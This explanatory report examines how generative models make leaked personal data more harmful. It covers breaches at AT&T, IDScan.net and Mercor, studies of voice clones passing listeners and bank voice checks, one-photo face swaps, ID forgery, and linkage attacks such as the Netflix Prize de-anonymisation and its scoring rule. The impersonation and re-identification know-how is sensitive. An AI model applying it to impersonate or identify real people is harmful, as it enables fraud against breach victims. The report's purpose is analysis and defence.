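# How generative AI changes the harm done by personal data that has already leaked

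## What leaks in a data breach, and why does it stay usable for years?

A data breach is unauthorised access to, or exposure of, data that an organisation holds about people. An intruder might copy a customer database, or an employee might accidentally leave a server open to anyone who finds its address. The data that gets out is the leak. Securing the server afterwards doesn't retrieve the leaked data. Criminals pass copies to one another for years, and some copies resurface long after the victims have forgotten the company that lost their data.

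Generative models, which are AI systems that produce new text, images, audio or video from patterns learned in training, give old leaked data new uses. A photograph or short recording can be used to make a fake that looks or sounds like its subject, and a language model can help sort and match records that once took a specialist to untangle. Whether a breach that looked limited when it happened becomes more harmful as tools improve depends first on what leaked.

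### Data that a victim can change, and data that stays

An identifier is data that singles out a person, such as a name or a licence number. An authenticator is something a person uses to prove who they are, such as a password or a security key. Unlike an identifier, an authenticator works only as long as nobody else has it. Much of the damage from breaches comes from organisations that accept identifiers as authenticators. The standard American example is the Social Security number, a nine-digit number that the US government issues for tax and benefits. Banks and telephone companies have long treated knowledge of the number as evidence of identity, although every employer and lender a person has dealt with may hold a copy.

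Permanent data is data that a person cannot change, or can change only with difficulty. Commonly leaked items range from permanent to changeable.

| Leaked item | How organisations use it | How far the victim can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Authenticator | Fully, within minutes, on each account that uses it |
| Payment card number | Identifier for an account, often enough to buy with | Fully; the bank issues a new card |
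| Scan of a driving licence | Proof of identity | Partly; the card expires and its number may change, but the face and birth date on it remain |
| Social Security number | Identifier, often misused as an authenticator | Rarely; the government replaces it only in exceptional cases |
| Face photo | Both | Hardly at all |
| Voice recording | Both | Hardly at all |
| Date of birth | Identifier, often a security question | Never |

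A leaked password can be changed, but it can circulate for as long as permanent data such as a date of birth. In January 2026, Greg Pollock of the security firm UpGuard found one of his old passwords in a database, along with several machine-made variations. One was in lower case, and others changed his Gmail address to a Yahoo one. None of them worked. Leaked data stays usable only while it still matches something that a person or machine will accept, which may be a lifetime for a face or a date of birth.

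### Sale, free release and repackaging

A thief with a newly stolen database can sell it whole, sell single records through a search site, or demand money from the breached organisation to keep it private. Some thieves eventually publish the file for free. Anyone can then clean it up, merge it with other files and offer the result as new.

Customer records attributed to the American telephone company AT&T appeared online repeatedly over four years. According to ComplexDiscovery's *AT&T Repackaged Data Leak 2025* (2025), the hacking group ShinyHunters offered data on more than 70 million customers in August 2021, at a starting price of $200,000. AT&T denied that the data came from its systems. In March 2024 the data appeared on the dark web, which users reach through anonymising software, and AT&T then acknowledged that it concerned about 73 million current and former customers. On 15 May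 2025, and again on 3 June, someone posted what they called AT&T's customer database on a Russian-language crime forum. It held more than 86 million records, with nearly 44 million Social Security numbers in plain text.

The 2025 file joined data that had been in separate files in the 2024 release, so one record now gave a customer's name, address, birth date and Social Security number. ComplexDiscovery first described the file as newly decrypted, but corrected itself after AT&T pointed out that the Social Security numbers and birth dates were already in plain text in 2024. AT&T had notified customers that year and did not plan to do so again. A buyer with the separate files and a little skill could have joined them a year earlier, so the new danger is that less skilled buyers no longer have to do that work. ComplexDiscovery stated that repackaging raises the danger "exponentially", but had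 no measurement to support this. Its account also leaves some doubt about where all the records came from, since the seller credited a different breach and the file had more records than the number of customers AT&T had acknowledged.

Stolen data can be released for free much sooner. Trend Micro's *National Public Data Breach* (2024) describes how the group USDoD claimed to have stolen records from a background-check company. Four months after making that claim, the group reportedly gave away most of the data, 2.7 billion records. Trend Micro put the number of distinct Social Security numbers in them at 272 million.

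That file may well be part of the database in which Pollock found his old password. *Social Insecurity* (Pollock, 2026) describes how his team found a server that its owner had left open to the internet, with about 3 billion pairs of email addresses and passwords and 2.7 billion records with Social Security numbers. Pollock suspected that someone had combined data from earlier breaches, and named National Public Data and the 2015 theft from the US government's personnel office as possible sources. UpGuard alerted the FBI and the hosting company, and public access ended on 21 January.

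To estimate the data's age, Pollock searched the passwords for celebrity names. One Direction, a boy band that broke up in 2016, appeared 5,032 times, while "btsarmy", the name for fans of a Korean group that became famous in America a little later, appeared twice. "obama" appeared 655 times and "trump" 265. Pollock's best guess was that the passwords dated from around 2015. The method is clever but rough, and it dates only the passwords, because Social Security numbers don't reflect what was popular at the time.

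The quality of the data was poor. About half the Social Security numbers in a sample of 2.8 million records were distinct. At that rate the full set would contain more than a billion different numbers, several times the population of the United States, so a large share must be wrong or invented. Pollock looked up a friend and found four records with three different Social Security numbers, one of them correct. That friend had noticed no attempt at identity theft. Another friend in the data had been a victim, and Pollock took the two cases as evidence that criminals were actively using the data and had not yet reached everyone in it. Two people are too few to show that, and the second never learned how the thieves got her details. The first case does show that a correct number can be in such a collection without any visible misuse.

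SOCRadar's *U.S. Elasticsearch Leak* (2026) describes another open database, which the security firm found, with over 676 million American identity records. They included full Social Security numbers, dates of birth, past addresses and telephone numbers, and the total again suggested that someone had been collecting data from many places.

### IDScan.net: 153 million licences or 13 million people

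Two breaches in 2026 involved images and recordings of people as well as text about them. The larger was at IDScan.net, a Louisiana company whose machines check identity documents for car rental firms, entertainment venues and cannabis dispensaries. Brian Krebs, an independent journalist, broke the story on 1 September (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). He reported that a new dark web service named Nexus was selling scans of identity documents, and that its owner had offered Krebs's own Virginia driving licence as a free sample.

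Nexus did not name the company it had stolen the images from, but Krebs worked it out from the images, many of which had a date and time in the file name. His own licence was scanned on a day in June 2025 when he had flown to a family funeral. He searched for more than a dozen friends and relatives, with their permission, and found nine, all of whom had been travelling on or near the dates in their files. The collection contained no passports, which suggested that the scans had not come from airports, since Krebs had shown airport security a passport that day. His mother's licence was scanned within seconds of his, and the two of them had handed over their licences together at a Hertz car rental desk. Zach Edwards, a privacy researcher, had not rented a car, but a cannabis dispensary in Las Vegas had scanned his licence on the trip that matched his file. Both businesses had links to IDScan.net,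 which listed Hertz as a customer and had announced an exclusive agreement with the dispensary's owner.

The files were unusually detailed. Krebs's record held six images, showing the front and back of the card in ordinary, infrared and ultraviolet light. IDScan.net's machines examine cards under infrared and ultraviolet light, so a buyer received much of what the machines had recorded. Larry Baldwin, a researcher at the security firm Cybera who also found his licence on Nexus, worried about people in hiding, such as those who have fled a violent partner, because they can move house and change their name but can do little about their face.

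The number of people affected is still disputed. Nexus advertised more than 153 million driving licences from the United States and Canada, over 10 million identity cards, more than 3 million travel documents and at least 579,000 medical cards. Krebs thought the claim credible because a blank search returned some 11.5 million pages with about 15 results each, which matches the site's total for all documents. *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that IDScan.net told the Illinois attorney general on 17 September that it preliminarily estimated 13 to 15 million people were affected. The company did not explain how it reached this figure, and it had not seen the complete stolen set because "full access to the information required payment".

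Part of the gap may come from counting different things. Nexus's figure of 153 million is the sellers' own count of records, while IDScan.net's provisional estimate of 13 to 15 million is a count of people. A dispensary may scan a regular customer at every visit, and IDScan.net advertised 21 million checks a month, so 153 million scans would be little more than seven months of business. But each person would have to appear ten to twelve times on average to explain the whole gap. Krebs's own search is weak evidence that the number of people is higher than the company's estimate. Fifteen million people are fewer than one in ten American licence holders, yet he found nine of the dozen or more people he looked for. The evidence is weak because his friends and family probably travel more than most people, and some of them travelled together.

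IDScan.net and the sellers also gave conflicting dates. The company said the intruders had access between 1 April and 2 September 2026, while the sellers claimed to have been copying data for over a year. Krebs's scan from June 2025 is consistent with either account if the company had kept it in storage.

The FBI's New Orleans office opened an investigation on the day Krebs published, and within hours the Nexus site had been replaced by a message that the service was no longer available. *Multiple Class Action Lawsuits Filed Against IDScan* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that several victims had sued by 7 September. The site's closure reveals little about where the data is now, because nobody outside the group knows who bought records or holds copies. On 23 November, six members of Congress, including Senators Brian Schatz and Marcia Blackburn, wrote to several identity verification companies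 to ask how they handle and protect such data. *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the letter, which said they expected the breach to be hard to remedy "even where no further crime is committed". The article also reports more than 150 million victims, treating the sellers' count of records as a count of people.

### Mercor: what the attackers showed and what they claimed

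Mercor, a San Francisco startup, recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training data for AI companies. Applicants do recorded interviews with an AI system. In March 2026 attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to AI services, and used the code to collect login credentials from companies that had installed the tool. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) confirms that an intruder had access to some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded personal data.

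The extortion gang Lapsus$ took credit for the breach. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by 2 April the gang had posted samples that appeared to include internal Slack messages, ticketing data and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. It claimed to have far more, about four terabytes in all. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) gives the gang's breakdown as 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity documents such as passports. But *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* (Smalley) reported a claim of only hundreds of gigabytes.

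Mercor finished its investigation in June. Mercor (2026) said that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, without giving a number, and that it had no evidence of fraudulent use. The copy of its notice on the Massachusetts government's website leaves blank the part that lists each recipient's affected data, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the files included interviews or passports. Mercor offered the people affected two years of credit monitoring, which alerts them to changes in their credit file but does not protect a copied face or voice.

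The lawsuits allege a much bigger loss. Lisa Gill of Hawaii, who sued on 1 April, accuses the company of failing to encrypt sensitive data or to require more than a password at login, and estimates that more than 40,000 people had personal information exposed, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. The plaintiffs in *Ananthula v. Mercor*, filed on 21 April, allege that the exposed data included recorded interviews, facial biometric data, background checks, tax and bank details, and screenshots that monitoring software took on contractors' own computers, according to *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by their lawyers at Hausfeld. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* reports that Mercor faced at least seven class actions by 23 April. Mercor has denied the claims and called them speculative, according to teiss' *AI recruitment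 startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*.

The claim that the attackers took four terabytes of voice samples from 40,000 people is poorly sourced. It appears to originate with *4TB of voice samples were just stolen from 40,000 AI contractors*, a page by Oravys, which sells forensic analysis of voice recordings. The page misdates the gang's posting to 4 April, although Hartman had already described it on 1 April, and it cites an FBI loss total for calendar year 2026 before that year had ended. Its headline describes all four terabytes as voice samples, but the gang's own breakdown lists almost a quarter as source code. The figure of 40,000 matches Gill's estimate of how many people had personal data of any kind in the breach, not only voice recordings. Oravys cites an index leaked by the attackers as its source, and no better source confirms the claim.

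Recorded interviews contain voices, and if the gang's account of what it stole is true, the data includes speech, faces and passports from the same people. That is why Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* treated the breach as serious, though it wrote only that the data "appears to include" them. The number of voices in the stolen data will remain unknown until Mercor or a court discloses which files the intruder downloaded.

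## How do generative models turn leaked photos, voices and ID documents into impersonation?

If the files stolen from Mercor do include recorded interviews, each interview probably contains far more speech than a voice-cloning system needs, which is now only a few seconds. Some face-swapping systems need only one photograph. A leak of recordings or photographs therefore adds to a thief's impersonation capability, meaning whatever someone needs to pass as a particular person to another human or to an automated check. Without a generative model, a thief with a stolen recording has only the words the speaker happened to say, and a thief with a stolen photograph has only a still image, which can't show the person turning their head or answering a question.

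### How a short recording becomes a voice clone

A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. In many cloning systems, a neural network called a speaker encoder reduces a recording to a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes how the voice sounds regardless of the words spoken. A speech generator then uses the embedding to turn text into audio in that voice. The system learns how differences in the numbers correspond to differences in sound by training on recordings of many people. It can then imitate the voice of someone absent from its training data from a single recording, as *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025) describes for one research system. Other systems take the recording together with its transcript and continue in the same voice, much as a language model continues a text.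 *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches within one freely downloadable system and found no clear winner.

Criminals were already cloning voices in 2019, when they used a clone to trick a chief executive into sending them $243,000, according to Wang, Chen and colleagues in *From One Stolen Utterance*. Since then, the amount of speech needed to clone a voice has fallen sharply. Earlier tests of cloning as an attack either copied people whose voices were already in the training data or needed between five minutes and an hour of speech from each victim. Wang and colleagues used one utterance of at most 15 seconds and five ready-made systems, without manually editing the output. A voicemail greeting or a fragment of a customer service call that was too short to be much use when it leaked in, say, 2018 is now long enough to clone a voice.

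Cloning also became cheap. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists three free systems that take between ten minutes and two hours to adapt to a new voice, and three commercial services that charge from about $0.73 to $645 per speaker. In January 2024, American voters received an automated call in a clone of President Biden's voice. The man who made the audio received $150 for it, and the platform he used offered cloning for as little as $5 a month, according to *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025).

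### What listeners can tell

Barrington and her colleagues cloned the voices of 220 American volunteers from two short recordings each. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, who judged whether both clips were of the same person and did not know that some voices were synthetic. Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and classified it as real or AI-generated. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) asked 1,290 listeners to match speakers in the same way, using the voices of 100 public figures. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), 50 listeners classified 40 cloned and 40 real voices as human or AI. Baroudi and colleagues set the hardest test for a clone. Three listeners heard it beside a real recording of the same words and were asked to choose the real one.

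| Question to the listener | Speech behind each clone | Result for clones | Result for real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same speaker? (Barrington and colleagues) | Two short recordings | Median listener answered "same" 83% of the time | 100% |
| Same speaker? (Tang and Groh) | One recording, about 12 seconds on average | 59% of answers were "same" | 69% |
| Human or AI? (Barrington and colleagues) | Two short recordings | 39% of answers were "human" | 67% |
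| Human or AI? (Lavan and colleagues) | About four minutes | 58% of answers were "human" | 62% |
| Which of two clips is real? (Baroudi and colleagues) | One utterance | Listeners chose the clone in 27% to 36% of rounds for the best system, and in 9% at most for the others | Guessing would give 50% |

The results of the two matching tests are closer than they look. Tang and Groh took their real recordings from separate interviews and podcasts, and listeners judged two genuine recordings of one person to be different people almost a third of the time. They accepted clones ten percentage points less often than genuine recordings. Barrington's volunteers recorded all their answers through the same web application, probably on one device, which makes genuine pairs easy to match. In both tests, listeners accepted clones far more often than they mistook two real people for the same person, which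 happened in 26% of Tang and Groh's trials and in 11% for Barrington's median listener.

The spread in the other tests' results is probably related to breathing and background noise. Baroudi's three listeners said they recognised real recordings by their background sounds, breaths and changes of pace, while the clones kept a steady rate. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and noise from every clip, including the real ones, and regenerated clones with audible faults. Their listeners' accuracy was close to chance. A criminal can also discard bad clones, so the cleaned-up test may be closer to a prepared voicemail. The side-by-side test doesn't resemble a phone call, because nobody on a call plays the real voice for comparison.

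None of the four tests used relatives or colleagues of the people cloned. Tang and Groh's listeners could name the speaker in only about a fifth of trials, even though all the speakers were public figures. Evidence from the wider literature is also limited. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues that estimated people's accuracy at spotting fake audio to be 62%, but that estimate is based on eight results and has a wide margin of error.

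### Why voice checks by machine are easier to fool

An automated voice check also works with speaker embeddings. It stores an embedding *a* from the customer's enrolment recording, computes an embedding *b* from the new recording, and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The result is 1 for identical directions and around 0 for unrelated ones, and the check accepts the speaker if the result exceeds a chosen threshold. Some developers train cloning systems on nearly the same quantity. For example, the research system described above has an optional training penalty that grows as the embedding of the synthetic speech moves away from that of the original speaker. A cloning system can therefore learn to score higher on the check while listeners still notice something wrong. Tang and Groh similarly argue that a bank's system trained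 only on who produced a recording would probably accept clones that listeners hear as somebody else.

Hong and colleagues set the threshold of a voice verification model so strictly that only one ordinary impostor in 10,000 would pass. When they tested it on clones of 50 Mandarin speakers, it accepted 43%, 56% and 83% of the clones from three free cloning systems. They refer to commercial verification systems, but the model they describe is one they trained themselves on a public dataset. Each clone also used 20 minutes of speech, much more than most leaks would supply for one person.

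The tests by Wang and colleagues address both objections. With one short utterance per victim, their clones passed three open-source verification models more than 96% of the time and deceived 30 human listeners 68% of the time. They also tested a national bank's live service, where a clone passed verification within three attempts for more than 69% of the users in the experiment. The bank acknowledged the weakness and asked for a six-month delay before publication, so its system may have improved since.

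Many organisations add a detector that looks for signs of synthesis, regardless of who is speaking. Hong and colleagues trained one that had an error rate of 0.83% on clones from generators in its training data. On 326 recordings that included clones from eight unfamiliar generators, the rate rose to 24.84%. Background noise also raised it, to 16%, but training on noisy recordings cut this to under 3%. New generators are the harder problem because developers release them faster than anyone retrains detectors.

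Baroudi and colleagues tested a standard detector, trained on clones from 2019, on clones from the system that had best fooled their listeners. In one set-up it flagged 1% of the clones and 17% of the genuine recordings. The detector was good at catching clones from another system, but listeners also found those unconvincing. The researchers used the detector as its makers distribute it, so a better one might do well.

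### Consent checks in commercial products

In March 2025 Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six companies took no basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Their products had no technical means of limiting cloning to people who had agreed to it, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025). IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that users only had to tick a box confirming that they had the legal right to the voice, or make a similar statement. One of the other two products required a recorded statement of consent, but Consumer Reports thought that people could easily get around this requirement.

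More than a year later, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) alleged in a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general that one of the six still had "virtually no meaningful safeguards". Stricter products would stop casual users and leave a record of who cloned what. They would not stop someone who downloads a free model and runs it at home, and the system that fooled Baroudi's listeners most often was a free model of this kind.

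### Faces from one photograph

A deepfake is a synthetic or altered image, audio clip or video that presents a real person as saying or doing something they did not. In a face swap, one network converts the victim's photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents their facial identity. Another network redraws each frame of a video of someone else with the victim's face, keeping the original pose, expression and lighting. An animated portrait makes the victim's photograph move to match another person's movements or speech audio.

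The face swaps that became notorious in the late 2010s needed a separate model for each victim, trained on hundreds or thousands of images, so most early victims were celebrities. By 2020, there were research methods that worked from one picture. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) used one of them on celebrity faces. Converting a ten-minute high-definition video took 11 to 12 minutes, which is slightly too slow for a live call, though a lower resolution would have been fast enough. At high resolution, the results were worse than those of a method that used a model prepared for each face. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) reports live face swaps in webcam sessions with six volunteers, run on one computer with one graphics card. Someone whose only leaked image is a profile picture or a licence photograph is now a possible target, provided the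 picture is reasonably sharp.

Evidence on whether such swaps fool face-matching software is weaker than the evidence on voices. *ID-Eraser* (2026) proposes altering a photograph before its owner shares it, so that swaps made from it no longer resemble the owner. The alteration considerably lowered match scores on two commercial face-verification services, which implies that swaps made from unaltered photographs had scored as good matches. The test measured similarity but not how often the services would accept a swap. The defence can't protect a photograph that has already leaked, since the thief has the unaltered version.

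How well people spot synthetic faces depends on the generator. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, showed 524 participants real photographs and faces from five generators dating from 2020 to 2025. The newer generators' faces were not consistently harder to spot. Training in typical flaws, such as misshapen teeth or over-smooth skin, improved accuracy, and 342 participants who came back five months later had kept most of the benefit. But the synthetic faces were of people who do not exist. Spotting a fake of a known face, moving and talking on a small screen, is a different task, and the flaws taught in the study may not appear when the fake is made from a real photograph.

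### Forged documents that begin with real ones

Before 2022, a forger with a scan and ordinary editing software could already change a name or replace a portrait, but matching the typeface and repairing the patterned background took skill. Image models can now do both from a written instruction, though a leaked document in English is currently much easier to alter than one in Bengali. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026) describes 200 attempts to have image models write text into document fields. The characters were properly formed in 98% of English fields, 12% of Chinese ones and 6% of Bengali ones.

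In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) considers the danger overrated. He asked several publicly available image models for document images and examined the results as a document specialist would. The models copied the general look but failed to reproduce traces of real manufacture, such as engraving, layered printing and inks that change with the light. This is one expert's judgement, with no count of successes and failures. He also suggests that underground sellers of fake documents rely mainly on templates, possibly taken from leaked documents, and use generative models to help with portraits and signatures. If he is right, leaked scans matter more to forgers than the models do.

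The disagreement arises partly because an officer holding a card can tilt it and feel its surface, while an online service sees only an image. In the survey's June 2026 test, nine publicly available models, some built to detect forgeries and some general-purpose, accepted between 24% and 37% of the forgeries at their normal settings. The test used 560 photographs of 140 forged cards and 136 photographs of genuine ones. When the threshold was strict enough to accept only 1% of forgeries, every model rejected more than 70% of the genuine documents, too many for any business to tolerate. The test used few forged cards, and commercial checking services may do better with private training data, but these models are inadequate on their own.

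### Messages in the victim's manner

A language model can imitate a person's writing from examples in its input. A few dozen leaked emails show the person's usual greetings, sentence length and mistakes, and other leaked records supply facts such as the name of their bank, a recent purchase or their manager's first name. The samples that Mercor's attackers posted appeared to include internal Slack messages, which would provide both examples of a person's writing and facts about them.

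Until late 2022, few people outside the technology industry used models that could write convincing messages. A fraudster could send the same clumsy text to a million addresses or spend an hour writing a good letter to one person. With a model, the good letter now takes hardly more effort than the clumsy one, in any major language, and the model can also answer the reply within seconds. The personal facts in a message probably persuade people more than its style does. Most people don't know how their bank's staff write, but they notice when a caller knows their account number. Style matters more when the supposed sender is a friend or colleague, and a short text message gives the reader very little of it to examine. The same model can write the script for a voice clone.

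### Why a matched set is worth more

A face, a voice, a document and an identity number are more useful to an impersonator if they all belong to the same person. Many checks compare one item with another, such as the face on the camera with the portrait on the licence, or the name on a payslip with the name on a tax form, so a convincing fake of one item fails if it doesn't match the others.

Suppose a thief must pass three parts of a check. If the parts are independent, the chance of passing all three is

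*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃

In an invented example, a thief with good material for one part might have a 90% chance of passing that part and a 5% chance of passing each of the other two, which gives about 0.2% overall if the checks are independent. With good material for all three, the chance is 73%. Real checks are not independent, because a clerk who is careless about the document is probably careless about the face. That helps the thief with an incomplete set, but that thief's overall chance cannot exceed 5%, the chance on the weakest part.

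An experiment with loan documents suggests that human reviewers catch forgeries by noticing contradictions. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents replaced the names, addresses and account numbers in 47 genuine bank statements, payslips and tax forms but left the amounts and layouts unchanged. This produced 134 forged files for three fictitious applicants. Three people with loan-processing experience each reviewed one applicant's files without knowing that anything was false. Of their 132 judgements, 14 (10.6%) raised a concern that pointed to an actual change, and all 14 were about numbers that didn't agree. When reviewers thought a page looked edited, the features they pointed to were also in the genuine statement. They caught no changes in the 31 files without contradictory numbers.

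Ren and three co-authors list as their affiliation a company that sells detection software, which benefits if people are shown to miss fakes. The study also included no untouched files, and three freelancers paid a fixed fee of $25 or $30 may not work as carefully as a bank's own staff. Still, the contradictions came from swapping one identity for another, and someone who starts with a real person's matching documents doesn't need to make them agree.

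Some leaked records already link a person's details to one another. A driving licence shows a face, name, birth date, address and licence number in one image, so the buyer of an IDScan.net record doesn't have to work out which face goes with which number. If the gang's account of the Mercor files is true, those files would also include a voice. By contrast, the collection of Social Security numbers that Pollock examined listed three different numbers for one of his friends, so a thief would have had to guess which one to use.

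Generators are also starting to produce face and voice together. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes a video generator that could clone a voice from a short recording after one small addition and fairly brief extra training. Across 30 speakers, its speech scored closer to the target voice than speech from five dedicated cloning systems, as measured by three speaker-recognition models.

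Much fraud doesn't require a photo, voice recording and ID document from the same person. A stolen card number may be enough to buy something, and a frightened parent on the phone may not ask for any proof beyond the voice.

### Sexualised deepfakes

Generative models can use a leaked photograph alone to make a nude or sexual image with a real person's face, and that person can suffer humiliation, harassment or blackmail even if every viewer knows the image is false. When making such images required hundreds of pictures of the target, ordinary people had some protection because few photographs of them were available. Methods that work from one photograph remove that protection.

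Many people have already put their face online, so a breach adds little new material for them. It adds more for people who kept their pictures private, including those in hiding. A breach may also connect the face to a name, an address, an employer or a list of contacts. A scan of a driving licence, for example, links the face to a name and address. A blackmailer needs to know whom to threaten and where to send the image.

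Since 2 December 2026 the European Union has banned AI "nudification" apps, which make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers added it to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, through an amending law that came into force in July (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The ban should make these apps harder to find and pay for, but it will do less to stop people who run a free model on their own computers, and it cannot retrieve photographs that have already leaked.

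## How are separate leaks joined into one profile of a person?

Few leaks tie a person's details together as well as a scanned driving licence does, so a thief who wants a fuller picture of someone usually has to work out which records in different files are about the same person. A linkage attack joins such records to identify the person or learn more about them. The attacker makes the link using outside information, called auxiliary data, which may come from another leak, a public register, a social media page or a chat with one of the victim's colleagues.

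An ordinary database program can match two leaked files if both list email addresses or Social Security numbers, and could do so long before generative models existed. Linking is harder when the files share no such identifier, when someone has removed the names, or when the information is in letters and chat messages instead of columns. Language models make the most difference in these cases.

Removing names was once a standard way to make records safe to share, but the remaining details could still identify people. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) showed this with the voter register of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which Sweeney bought for $20. The register listed the name, address, birth date, sex and ZIP code (the American postal code) of 54,805 people. Many states also collected hospital records and passed them to researchers and companies without names,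 but often with the patient's birth date, sex and ZIP code. Anyone with both files could match those three fields and link a name to a diagnosis. Sweeney's earliest example was the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, according to *How unique am I?*, a page from AboutMyInfo, a project she leads.

### How few facts single out one person

The amount that a fact reveals about someone's identity can be measured in bits. If a fact is true of a fraction *p* of people, learning it provides

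information = −log₂(*p*) bits

Each bit of information halves the number of candidates, so singling out one of about 340 million US residents takes about 28.3 bits (log₂ 340,000,000). Rare facts provide more bits than common ones. *Quantifying the information content of personal data* (2017) uses the example of tongue rolling. If three-quarters of people can do it, learning that someone can provides only 0.4 bits, while learning that someone can't provides 2 bits.

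The three facts that Sweeney matched provide more than enough bits in total:

| Fact | Possible values | Bits if people were spread evenly | Bits allowing for uneven spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP code | About 33,000 | 15.0 | 13.8 |
| Birth date | 36,500 (every day in 100 years) | 15.2 | 14.9 |
| Sex | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All three | About 2.4 billion combinations | 31.2 | 29.7 |

The last column comes from *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, which accounts for the large differences in population between ZIP codes and for there being fewer old people than young ones. Both totals exceed 28.3 bits, but not everyone is unique. Even if all 2.4 billion combinations were equally likely, about 13% of Americans would share theirs with somebody else by chance. The real percentage is higher because people live in clusters.

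Sweeney estimated from 1990 census summaries that 87% of the US population, or 216 million of 248 million people, were probably unique by ZIP code, birth date and sex. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) put the figure at 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle couldn't explain the gap because he lacked details of Sweeney's method. He suspected that the 1990 tables were partly responsible, since the only ones arranged by ZIP code grouped ages into five-year bands. His lower estimates are safer to use because he described his method in full so that others could check it.

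Golle started from the number of people of each age and sex in each ZIP code and assumed that births fall evenly across the year. If *n* people share a ZIP code, sex and birth year, the chance that none of the others has the same birthday as a given member of the group is

(364/365)^(*n* − 1)

For people under 50, the typical group has about 200 members, so each member has a 58% chance of being the only one with their birthday. In a group of 20, the chance is 95%. The least identifiable Americans were 21-year-old men in the ZIP code of Camp Pendleton, a military base in California. There were 4,100 of them, so almost all of them shared a birthday with someone else in the group. Students in college towns are also hard to identify. Above age 50, the groups get smaller, and the share of people with a unique birthday rises quickly.

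The day and month of birth do the most to single a person out. With only the year, ZIP code and sex, Golle found that 0.2% of people were unique. People who are not unique can still be easy to identify. When he used the county instead of the ZIP code, 15% of people were unique by sex and full birth date, but 44% were in a group of five or fewer who shared those details. One more fact, such as an employer or a first name, could often identify the right person in such a group.

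To name someone whose details are unique in a population, an attacker also needs a list that includes that person. In a later project, Sweeney tried to name volunteers who had put their DNA data online without their names. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports that about 579 had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex, and that she named 241 of them, or 42%, using voter rolls and other public records. The project's organisers confirmed 97% of the names, after allowing for nicknames. Voter rolls leave out everyone who hasn't registered. The National Public Data leak may include many of them, although the duplicates and wrong numbers in such collections would cause false matches.

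### The Netflix Prize attack

Leaked records can be matched on almost any detailed record of a person's habits, as well as on birth dates and ZIP codes. In October 2006 Netflix published 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a $1 million contest to improve its recommendations. It told contestants that "all customer identifying information has been removed". *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that an attacker who knew a little about a subscriber's viewing could usually find that subscriber's record.

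The attacker starts with auxiliary data, in this case a few films that the target has seen, with approximate ratings and dates. A program compares these with every record in the release and gives each record a score:

score = Σ *w*ᵢ × *c*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = 1 / log(*n*ᵢ)

Here *c*ᵢ measures how closely the record's rating and date for film *i* match what the attacker knows, and *n*ᵢ is the number of subscribers who rated the film. A film with 100 ratings therefore counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000. As in the tongue-rolling example, the rarer fact leaves fewer candidates.

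The record with the highest score may still be the wrong one. Netflix had published the ratings of only about an eighth of its subscribers, so the target might not be in the data at all. The program therefore accepts the best record only if it stands out from the rest:

(best score − second-best score) / standard deviation of all scores ≥ 1.5

Otherwise it reports no match. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested this rule by deleting the target's record and running the program again. In most cases, the program correctly reported no match.

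The attack picked out 99% of records using eight ratings, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%. Finding one record among 480,189 takes about 19 bits of information, and for the remaining 32% the attacker lacked only about 3 bits, which leaves roughly eight candidates.

Those tests drew the attacker's knowledge from the Netflix records themselves. For a more realistic trial, the researchers took the public ratings of a few dozen users of the film website IMDb. They found two likely matches in the Netflix data, which scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next-best candidates. For nearly all the other users, the gap was no more than 2 standard deviations. The researchers presented this as a proof of concept, since the sample was tiny and they could not confirm the matches.

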